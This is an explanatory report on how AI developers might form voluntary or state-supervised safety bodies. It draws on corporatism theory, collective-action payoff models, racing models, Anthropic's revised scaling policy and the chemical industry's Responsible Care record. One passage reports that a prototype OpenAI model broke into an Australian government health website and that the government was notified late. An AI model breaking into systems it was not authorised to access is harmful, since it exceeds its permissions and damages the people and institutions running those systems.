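# Collective bodies of AI developers for agreeing safety standards: voluntary and compulsory forms

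## What kinds of collective body can an industry form?

A sector body is an organisation through which the firms in an industry make joint decisions. Stockbrokers, nuclear plant operators and electricity grid operators all have such bodies. The decisions relevant here are about safety. Some sector bodies are voluntary, and a firm can join or leave and still do business. Others are backed by a statute that makes their rules binding on every firm in the industry, usually after a government agency has approved them. Many bodies combine voluntary and compulsory elements.

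In the autumn of 2026 the companies building the most capable AI models had to choose between founding their own body and accepting one under state supervision. On 15 September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers and itself answers to a federal agency. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies at first wanted federal oversight too. By late September they were going ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic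 AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Australia's government instead chose direct state regulation, which needs no sector body. On 10 November it announced that it would write safety duties for frontier AI companies into law and set up a regulator to enforce them.

### The developers and the standards

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly qualify. xAI, Meta and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also train large models, but people disagree about which of them count as frontier developers. Li Jia (2026), in the Chinese-language *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up an AI safety organisation*, reports that the three founders do not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or the many developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download,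 run and alter. A developer could still be included later if its model is capable enough.

Nobody has set the threshold for frontier AI. The Australian government describes it as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". In *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, the law firm Piper Alderman (2026) points out that the government's announcement contains no test for which companies or models this covers. The American founders intend to have their new body write the benchmarks. Whoever sets the threshold also decides which companies bear the cost of compliance, and probably which of them get a seat on the collective body.

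A safety standard is a written rule on how a firm builds, tests, releases or monitors a product, precise enough for someone to check compliance. The Australian plan, for example, would require a frontier company to keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, identify and manage the serious risks of its models, allow independent evaluation, notify the government rapidly of incidents, publish a safety and security framework, and respond as the rules change.

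These are still headings, and somebody has to supply the numbers and names that turn them into standards. Incident reporting shows why those details matter. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model broke into an Australian government health website. The company told the government in September, in a message to a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026). Lawyers could argue about whether a given delay is "rapid", but they would have less room to do so if the rule set a deadline in hours, named the office to call and listed the events that count. A testing standard would likewise need to specify which dangerous capabilities to test for, who runs the tests, how long the testers have the model before release, and what result stops the release.

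Li lists independent testing and incident reports among the tasks of the companies' own body too. One can therefore tell little about the kind of organisation from its duties, and has to look at how it makes decisions.

### Four questions to put to any sector body

1. Must firms belong? In a voluntary body a firm that resigns keeps its right to do business. Elsewhere resignation means leaving the trade, or the law does not allow it.
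2. Do the rules bind? A body may publish advice, or hold its own members to a contract, or make rules with the force of law for the whole industry.
3. Who approves the rules? The members may have the last word, or a supervisor may, meaning a government agency that can refuse a rule or send it back.
4. Who decides when members disagree? The answer may be nobody, a majority, a board with outsiders on it, or a public authority.

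The answers combine in several ways. The table runs from the loosest form to the tightest.

| Kind of body | Must firms belong? | Do the rules bind? | Who approves them? | Who decides a disagreement? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion club | No | No, it issues guidance | The members | The members, with no outside arbiter | Frontier Model Forum (AI) |
| Voluntary body with inspections | No | On members, through inspection and peer pressure | Its own board | Its own board | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (US nuclear plants) |
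| Standards body with legal force | No | Yes, on all owners, operators and users of the main grid | A federal energy regulator | Its board, though the regulator can send a standard back | North American Electric Reliability Corporation, in its US role |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | Yes, for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Yes, with fines and expulsion | The federal securities regulator | Its board; the regulator hears appeals in disciplinary cases | FINRA |
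| Compulsory chamber | Yes, by law | Yes, by law | A federal ministry | An elected assembly of employers and employees, under state supervision | German accident-insurance bodies |

The electricity row shows why membership and binding force are separate questions. A US grid company need not join the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, but the corporation's standards apply to it either way. In this report, a body is compulsory if its rules bind companies whether or not they join, so the corporation counts as compulsory. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, and a supervised SRO does this under a government agency.

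The rule for settling disagreements gets less attention than membership but can matter more. Two bodies with identical membership rules can produce very different standards because they settle disagreements differently. If every member must consent, the body can pass no standard stricter than its least willing member will accept. Majority voting removes that veto but lets a few large firms impose a rule that small ones can't afford. If an outside arbitrator decides, each side bargains based on what it expects the arbitrator to award.

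### Corporatism and pluralism

Political scientists worked out much of this for trade unions and employers' federations. In the early 1970s "corporatism" was almost a term of abuse, because Fascist Italy and Salazar's Portugal had used it for their own systems. In *Still the Century of Corporatism?*, Schmitter (1974) tried to make it a neutral term for how organised interests deal with the state. In a corporatist system, he wrote, a limited number of associations form "singular, compulsory, noncompetitive, hierarchically ordered and functionally differentiated categories". In other words, each sector has a single association with no rival, and everyone in the sector belongs to it. The state recognises or licenses these associations, and sometimes creates them.

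The definition centres on an exchange in which the association receives a monopoly on speaking for its sector and accepts certain controls on how it selects its leaders and what demands it makes.

Schmitter contrasts corporatism with pluralism, in which many voluntary associations compete for members and decide for themselves whom they represent. The state doesn't license them, grant any of them a monopoly or help choose their leaders. An AI industry would be pluralist if half a dozen rival trade groups lobbied the legislature, and corporatist if the government consulted one official chamber. Schmitter offered both as ideal types and thought that no existing system need match either completely, though Brazil and Portugal came rather close to corporatism.

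This definition needs two cautions when applied to safety bodies. First, Schmitter used "hierarchically ordered" to describe the internal structure of the associations, with local branches under regional and national ones. This report instead calls an arrangement hierarchical when a higher authority, usually the state, can require membership, change the rules and punish breaches. Second, his subject was representation, so the definition covers who must belong and what the state controls, but not whether an association's rules are binding or how its members settle disputes.

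Schmitter admitted that the definition groups Sweden with Portugal, which looks odd. He answered that each trait can come about in two ways. An association may be the only one in its sector because its competitors merged or died out, or because the state abolished them. It may have won its monopoly itself or been granted it by the government. The controls on its leaders may be mutually agreed or imposed. Where the traits develop from the associations themselves, he called the result societal corporatism, and his best examples were Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark. Where the state imposes them, he called it state corporatism, and his examples included Portugal, Spain, Brazil and Mexico.

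Later writers kept the distinction. Dictatorships used corporate bodies as what *Theories and practices of neocorporatism* (Streeck and Kenworthy, 2005) calls "transmission belts" for a ruling party, while Europe's postwar democracies let more voluntary groups govern some of their own affairs if they accepted that parliament came first. Only the second kind is a serious model for an industry body in a democracy. Schmitter also judged that corporatist and pluralist systems work quite differently but often produce broadly similar outcomes. He was comparing whole countries, not safety records, but his judgment is a reason to look at results before preferring one form on principle.

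### Associations as a source of order

A decade later, the question had moved from how associations speak for their members to how they govern them. Streeck and Schmitter (1985), in *Community, market, state: and associations?*, added associations to the three sources of social order that most theories recognise. Communities hold together through solidarity, markets coordinate people through competition, and states give orders and enforce them. Associations work by negotiation among a small number of organisations that recognise one another and can hold their own members to a bargain. The chapter appeared in *Private Interest Government*, a book named after arrangements in which an organised group, acting for its own reasons, carries out a public policy task.

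An AI company might test a model before release for any of four reasons. Its researchers may insist because their profession expects it, its customers may refuse to buy an untested model, a statute may require the test, or the company may have agreed to it with competitors in an association that sends in inspectors and can expel members. All four have familiar weaknesses. Professional norms give way under commercial pressure, customers cannot see most of the risk, and officials often know less than the engineers they regulate. An association has the engineers' knowledge, but their employers sit on its board, so there is a constant danger of capture, meaning control of the rule-making body by the firms it should restrain.

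Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made roughly this complaint in September 2026 when he accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Schmitter had listed a "political cartel" that existing participants design to keep newcomers out as one way the number of recognised associations could stay small.

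### The shadow of hierarchy

Associations rarely govern alone. An essay in The American Prospect (1991) described European arrangements in which the government takes part in the talks or waits in the background, and intervenes only if the talks reach an impasse. Its examples were Swedish wage bargaining, German apprenticeship and French environmental standards. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf's term for this, still in use, is negotiation in the "shadow of hierarchy". The parties reach agreement themselves because the state could otherwise impose a solution.

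Suppose that a rule the firms negotiate would cost a company *c*, while the rule the state would write in its place would cost *s*. If the company thinks the state will act with probability *p* after talks fail, failure has an expected cost of *p* × *s*, and the company does better to sign whenever *c* < *p* × *s*. With *s* at 10, it will accept a negotiated rule that costs less than 8 if *p* is 0.8, but less than 1 if *p* is 0.1. When state action is unlikely, talks therefore tend to produce a weak rule or none, however often the firms meet. This calculation leaves out any benefit the company gets from the rule itself, which may be large.

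The American talks of 2026 partly fit the pattern. According to Li, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government stepped in any further. That sounds like a threat to intervene, but President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes", so a company could reasonably set *p* low. The Australian announcement raises *p*, but only for companies that want to operate in Australia.

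### Two ends of a scale

"Voluntary" and "hierarchical" are therefore the ends of a scale, and most real bodies fall somewhere along it. Membership can become compulsory in practice even where no statute requires it. Schmitter noted that this can happen through social pressure, dues that employers deduct automatically, essential services, or the association gaining the power to license. If insurers covered only AI developers that belonged to a certain body, a developer could not leave that body without losing its insurance.

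A body with compulsory membership may still leave its firms to govern themselves almost entirely, if its supervisor approves every rule it receives and never opens an inquiry. The statute sets out the supervisor's powers, but how often the supervisor refuses a rule is a better guide to how closely the body is supervised.

A body can also rank high on one question and low on another. The planned AI authority is modeled on FINRA, but a federal agency must approve FINRA's rules, and a statute requires nearly every broker who serves the public to join. Without the agency, the founders or a board they appoint would approve the rules. If no statute required membership, a developer that disliked the rules could stay out, so its membership would depend on how much it stood to lose by doing that.

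## Why do rival firms agree on safety standards, and why do they break them?

How much a developer loses by staying out of a safety body depends mostly on what its rivals do. If they keep to the standard anyway, the developer may even gain by staying out. All the firms would do better if they all complied, but each would do better still as a free rider that leaves compliance to the others. Economists call this a collective action problem.

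### Five firms and one standard

In a hypothetical industry of five identical firms, complying with a safety standard costs each firm 6 in staff, computing time and delayed launches. Each firm that complies makes a serious accident less likely, which lowers the whole industry's risk of losing customers or facing hasty legislation. This reduction in risk is worth 2 to every firm, including the one that complied.

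If all five comply, each receives 5 × 2 = 10, pays 6 and keeps 4. If none comply, each receives 0. If only four comply, the fifth receives 4 × 2 = 8 and pays nothing.

| Number of other firms complying | Result for a firm that complies | Result for a firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |

In every row, the firm is better off by 4 if it skips the standard, because it saves 6 and loses only the 2 it would gain from its own compliance. This holds whatever the firm expects the others to do, so promises alone change nothing. If all five firms reason this way, each gets 0 instead of the 4 it would get if they all complied.

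Writing from inside OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies could find themselves in this position. They asked why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make a drug company pay for much of the harm it causes. In the example, a firm that expected to lose an extra 4 in damages or sales by skipping the standard would have no reason to skip it. AI companies face less of this pressure, because customers can't judge the safety of a complex model and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

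Because outsiders can be harmed, the firms' interest can also differ from the public's. The 2 in the example includes only benefits to the five firms, so the standard that suits them best may still be too weak for everyone else. Cooperation between rivals is not always welcome, either. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem, but customers gain from it.

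### Repeated dealings and hidden breaches

Real firms deal with each other more than once. Suppose the five firms play this game every period, and all comply until one breaks the standard. After that, none ever complies again. The firm that breaks the standard gets 8 once and 0 in every later period, whereas each firm gets 4 every period if they all keep complying.

The choice depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight a firm gives to next period's result compared with this period's. At a δ of 0.9, a gain of 10 next period counts as 9 today. Receiving 4 every period, starting now, is worth 4/(1 − δ), which is at least 8 when δ is at least 0.5. Reasonably patient firms will therefore keep the agreement without outside enforcement.

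They have to notice the breach, though. If it stays hidden for *k* periods, the defector collects 8 in each of them, worth 8(1 − δ^*k*)/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as defecting only if δ^*k* is at least 0.5.

| Periods before the others respond | Lowest discount factor at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Inspection therefore matters even in a body that cannot punish, because it shortens *k*, so less patient firms will also comply.

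A firm may also doubt that there will be another round. If it weights next period's payoff at 0.95 but thinks the game has only an even chance of continuing, its effective discount factor is 0.475, and it defects. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that if AI progress is very rapid, responsible development may be "more like a one-shot game". A developer that expects to be far ahead within a year has little to fear from rivals who stop cooperating the year after.

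The threat of permanent breakdown may not deter a firm from defecting, because the other four can still make 2 each by carrying on, and the defector knows they would hurt themselves by stopping. A false accusation could also end cooperation for good. Some willingness to forgive helps with mistakes, but it also reduces the penalty for deliberate cheating. Both approaches depend on everyone being able to recognise a breach, and a vague agreement may not make clear what counts as one.

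### Fines, resignations and outsiders

If a body catches a breach with probability *p* and fines the firm *F*, a lone defector expects 8 − *pF* instead of 8, so complying is at least as good when *pF* is at least 4. The fine must be at least 8 if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and at least 40 if they catch one in ten. A firm gains 4 by skipping the standard in every row of the first table, so the same fine works however many others comply. It also works on impatient firms.

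The body has to be able to collect the fine. A member of a voluntary body that faces a fine of 40 can resign instead of paying. Fines may also do little to deter very large harms. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes this problem for lawsuits, where a company that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it has little reason to worry about damages it could never pay.

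If one of the five firms stays outside from the start, the four that comply get 2 each and the outsider gets 8. With two firms outside, the three that comply break even and the outsiders get 6 each. If only two firms complied, they would lose 2 each.

With these numbers, a firm can gain by resigning from a body of five, without breaking any rule. The other four still gain by carrying on, so they probably will, and the firm that left makes 8 instead of 4. If one of the four then thinks of leaving too, it has to consider that the remaining three would gain nothing by continuing. If they gave up, the leaver would fall from 2 to 0, so it stays. The body settles at four members and one free rider.

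Thomas notes that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing discussion club. xAI's absence is weak evidence of free riding, because the Forum has no binding rules that a company could avoid by staying out.

### Small groups and unequal firms

The American economist Mancur Olson set out the general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He expected large groups to fail unless someone coerced their members or rewarded them for taking part. He thought small groups had better prospects because each member receives a larger share of the benefit and the others notice when somebody stops contributing.

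Varying the number of firms in the example shows the effect of shares. Suppose one firm's compliance costs it 6 and always produces a total benefit of 10, divided equally among all the firms. A monopolist receives all 10, so it complies without any agreement. With two firms, each gets 5 from its own compliance and gains only 1 by skipping it, so repeated dealings sustain cooperation at a discount factor of 0.2. With ten firms, the gain from skipping is 5 and the discount factor must be about 0.56, which isn't much above the 0.50 for five firms. In larger groups, the difficulty of detecting a breach probably matters more than the shrinking shares.

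The few frontier developers are a small group by this standard, but they are not identical. Suppose the biggest firm has so much to lose from an accident that its own compliance is worth 7 to it, against a cost of 6. It will comply even if no other firm does, and the others can benefit without complying. Olson called this a tendency for the small to exploit the great.

A small firm can also have an honest reason to refuse. If it has few customers to lose, each firm's compliance may be worth only 1 to it. If all five complied, it would gain 5 at a cost of 6, so it would be better off with no standard. This helps explain the complaint from Cohere's chief executive that the leading developers are forming a cartel. A rule with the same fixed cost for everyone can favour the large firms even if they wrote it in good faith.

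### Why one firm's accident hurts the others

Each firm receives a benefit of 2 from a rival's compliance because a rival's accident can hurt the firm too, though it might also send customers its way. King, Lenox and Barnett argued in 2002 that the firms in an industry share a "reputation commons". Outsiders often can't tell careful firms from careless ones, so they judge all of them by the worst news. Governments may also find it easier to impose one policy on every firm. The United States, for example, charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it could not establish which firms had filled them. Australia's planned duties will likewise apply to frontier companies in general, though the prototype that broke into the government health website was OpenAI's.

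Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, looked for this effect in share prices. They tracked the shares of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. Before December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, an average accident took about 0.3 per cent off the share price of other firms in the same line of business. In the five years after Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1 per cent. It became negligible once the industry had founded its own safety programme, Responsible Care.

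Accidents explain very little of the movement in share prices in this study, and the two authors do not claim that such small losses drove the firms to organise. Fear of another Bhopal is a more likely motive. The authors also found that membership gave a firm's shares no extra protection when a rival had an accident, so outsiders received the same benefit as members without paying for it, as in the example.

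The reputation motive has another weakness, which is that firms can repair a reputation by advertising and lobbying as well as by becoming safer.

The benefits of compliance may not add up firm by firm. Fauchart and Cowan (2014), in *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, argue that an industry's reputation is more and more often a "weak link" good, meaning it depends on the worst performer. Suppose each firm receives 10 if all five comply and nothing if one fails to. Each firm still nets 4 when all comply, but a lone defector now reduces its own benefit to zero, so it no longer gains by cheating.

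This makes the problem one of trusting rivals to comply rather than resisting the temptation to cheat. A firm that complies while another fails to loses 6, so it will comply only if it sees at least a 60 per cent chance that all four others will too, since 10 × 0.6 = 6. If it judges each rival separately, it must be about 88 per cent sure of each one.

Askell and colleagues list trust as one of five things that make cooperation more likely. The other four concern payoffs. Firms cooperate more readily if they gain more when all comply, lose less when others break the standard, gain less by breaking it themselves, and lose more when everyone breaks it. In the weak-link case, early inspections and published test results could be enough to get everyone to comply. In the original example, it would still take a fine, or the prospect of losing future cooperation, to make a firm comply.

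### Racing to be first

In the example so far, a firm that skips the standard only saves money. An AI firm might also release a more capable model before its rivals. Suppose this lead is worth another 12. A firm that defects alone now gets 20, so cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.8, and a fine deters defection only if *pF* is at least 16. If the lead is big enough to put the rivals out of business, they cannot punish the breach later.

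*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which the first team to build a powerful AI takes the whole prize. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's *s*, and success is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everybody. How much the losers mind a rival's success depends on "enmity", *e*. If *e* is 0, they don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, they find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

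Take the version in which no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at full safety if μ is large enough to make this more than 1. With five teams, and with μ and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With two teams it is 50 per cent. If five teams had half the enmity, it would be 60 per cent. These figures aren't forecasts, because the authors simply define the chance of disaster as 1 − *s*. What the calculation does show is how far teams may cut safety even when a disaster is the worst outcome for all of them.

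More surprisingly, they found that information can increase the danger. With two teams and the same values, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 per cent once each team knows its own capability, and is about the same if everyone's capability is public. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks.

This is awkward for a safety body, because when firms deal with each other repeatedly, inspections help them cooperate by revealing whether they comply. A body could in principle tell members who had passed a safety test without revealing how capable each model was. But this may be hard, because tests for dangerous capabilities measure capability. The authors also recognise that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

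It is unclear how closely AI development resembles this race. Askell and colleagues think it may have no finish line, with companies trying to stay ahead indefinitely. They also note that latecomers often beat pioneers by copying them and seeing where the market is going. Their own analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they describe as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. If that advantage is small, the five-firm example with repeated dealings is a better guide.

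### Firms that disagree about the danger

A developer may refuse a standard because it doesn't believe in the danger. Suppose one of the five firms thinks each firm's compliance is worth only 0.5 to it, while the others think it is worth 2. If everyone complied, this firm would expect a benefit of 2.5, but complying would cost it 6. Threatening to abandon the agreement has no effect on this firm, because it would prefer to have no agreement. Any firm that puts the benefit below 1.2 would prefer no standard at all, and any firm that puts it above 6 would comply alone. Only firms between these figures have the free-rider problem.

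Outsiders struggle to tell whether a firm doubts the danger or is free riding, and a free rider has every reason to claim doubt. One test is whether the firm supports a rule that would bind everyone. A free rider that cannot get an exemption should support it, since it prefers a payoff of 4 to a payoff of 0, while a sceptic should oppose it. The test is imperfect because a small firm would also oppose the rule if it were unusually expensive for that firm.

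The remedies also differ. A large enough fine would make the sceptical firm comply, but the firm would consider the fine unjust and fight the body that imposed it. Evidence from shared tests and incident reports might change its mind. Disagreement also affects firms that do believe in the danger. Askell and colleagues observe that if a cautious company thinks its rivals see little risk, it will expect them not to return its cooperation.

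### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set safety measures for each level of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. The promise did not depend on what other developers did.

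Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

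In the five-firm example, a firm that complies alone loses 4 but still helps the other four. Anthropic goes further and claims that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, which would make it a mistake even for a company that did not mind the loss. The claim depends on rivals being less careful and on Anthropic losing influence if it falls behind. Both assumptions are plausible, but they are also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling models.

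In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) added reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but uncertain results gave it only a weak case. It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that some of the strictest security measures might be impossible without government help.

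Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. He describes damage to trust, which makes later agreements more difficult even when every firm wants one.

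Anthropic's own account partly supports the critics. The company concedes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and careless rivals move ahead, "has not yet arisen". It had also managed its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse alone, with a reasonable burden. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, so acting first seems to have influenced rivals somewhat. Anthropic acted before the situation it feared arose, and gave ambiguous tests as one of its reasons, so Thomas, who wants compulsory membership of a supervised body, goes too far in writing that competition left the company no choice. The episode is better evidence that a company will not promise in advance to bear an unlimited burden alone.

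The new policy keeps some conditional promises. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their level of safety, and delay if it must. This resembles the strategy of complying as long as the others do, but one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. In the original example, four compliers still gain 2 each when one firm stays outside. A promise that lapses at the first defection gives up those benefits, although in a race the outside firm may win.

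Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, with independent bodies reviewing private companies on a voluntary basis in the meantime. For now it must judge its rivals' safety itself, and it expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

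## How well have voluntary safety bodies worked in other industries?

Anthropic's idea of voluntary reviews of AI developers by independent bodies has precedents. American chemical makers, nuclear utilities and offshore oil companies each set up a voluntary safety body after a disaster at one company hurt its whole industry. The nuclear body has by far the best reputation of the three, though by far the best data are on the chemical programme.

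### Chemicals: companies that graded themselves

Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The gas leak at Bhopal caused much of this fall. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In the late 1980s the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, observes that trade associations police their members' environmental practices only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

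A firm could leave the association and go on making chemicals, but every member had to adopt the codes. By the late 1990s about 180 members made most of the industry's output. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but left the results up to each firm. The pollution code, for example, called for an "ongoing reduction" in waste but did not specify how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

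Such a vague rule is hard to check, and at first there were no inspectors. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time of the study. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox attribute this partly to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may punish one another. The association relied mainly on embarrassment, with executives of leading firms putting pressure on laggards at regional meetings.

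Members had also promised to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 plants and asked nine questions about those policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the campaign group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

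### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the federal government. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

The study weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of chlorine gas does more harm than a pound of food colouring. It then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

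The firms that joined were bigger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than other firms in the same line of business. Economists call this adverse selection, and it probably happened because a firm with a poor record gains most from sharing a label with cleaner firms. In *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) treats adverse selection as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation, along with free riding and moral hazard, which here means keeping membership without doing the required work. He draws on a 2003 study in which he and Nash compared four trade-association programmes and concluded that a credible threat of expulsion helps keep the worst firms from joining.

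After 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was about 0.045 a year on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation among comparable plants, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The paper also compared firms with themselves before and after they joined or left. This gave a larger estimate, but too few firms had changed status to rule out chance. The paper therefore concludes more firmly that the programme did not help than that it did harm.

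The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while members' fell only about 2 points faster, so the industry total alone could easily have made the programme look like a success. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have changed outsiders more than members, perhaps by drawing attention to the firms that had not joined.

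This comparison cannot show whether the programme slowed firms down or attracted firms that would have been slow anyway. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to separate the two by finding reasons for joining that are unrelated to the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Membership also covers its plant in Louisiana, which faced no such pressure. If the Louisiana plant then pollutes less than similar plants outside the programme, membership is the likely cause. The method assumes that Dow learns nothing in New Jersey that makes cleaning up in Louisiana cheaper, which is debatable.

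Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, the two economists estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, while plants in general were cutting theirs by 4 per cent a year. The exact estimate deserves little weight, because an earlier version of the paper with fewer plants, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, could not distinguish the average effect on pollution per employee from zero. Its range ran from a 2 per cent cut to a 12 per cent rise. Neither version found evidence of a substantial reduction.

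### Fewer accidents, at least for a while

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, had a more encouraging result for accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. It estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 such accidents per 100 members' plants each year, a cut of 69 per cent. This estimate corrects for members' tendency to run more hazardous plants and for which firms chose to join. Before correction, members had more of these accidents, with 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 at other plants.

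That estimate is probably too high, because it implies that without Responsible Care the members would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at other firms. It is also statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would mean 1.59 accidents instead of the 2.25 expected without the programme, a cut of about 30 per cent, which would still be well worth having. Li and colleagues found no significant effect when they applied a similar method to the years from 1995 to 2010, so the benefit may not have lasted.

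In their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran use the costs to the company to explain why Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents by being more attentive. They have a reason to do so when the chief executive has to sign an annual report and defend it in front of other chief executives. Cutting emissions usually takes new equipment, and companies gained little from it because many of the emissions were legal. On this account, Responsible Care worked where safety already saved companies money but managers had neglected it.

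### What outside certification changed

*Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (The Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported that the industry answered its critics by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification. In 2002 the association also voted to require independent certification of the whole programme. The requirement took effect in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to get their first certificate, and they must renew it every three years.

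Third-party certification seems to have changed little, although it should have dealt with the most obvious weakness. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect on accidents.

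One likely reason is that the certificate covers a firm's management practices, so a plant with good procedures and high emissions can presumably pass. Another is that federal regulation had largely caught up with the programme by 2002, which left certifiers less to add.

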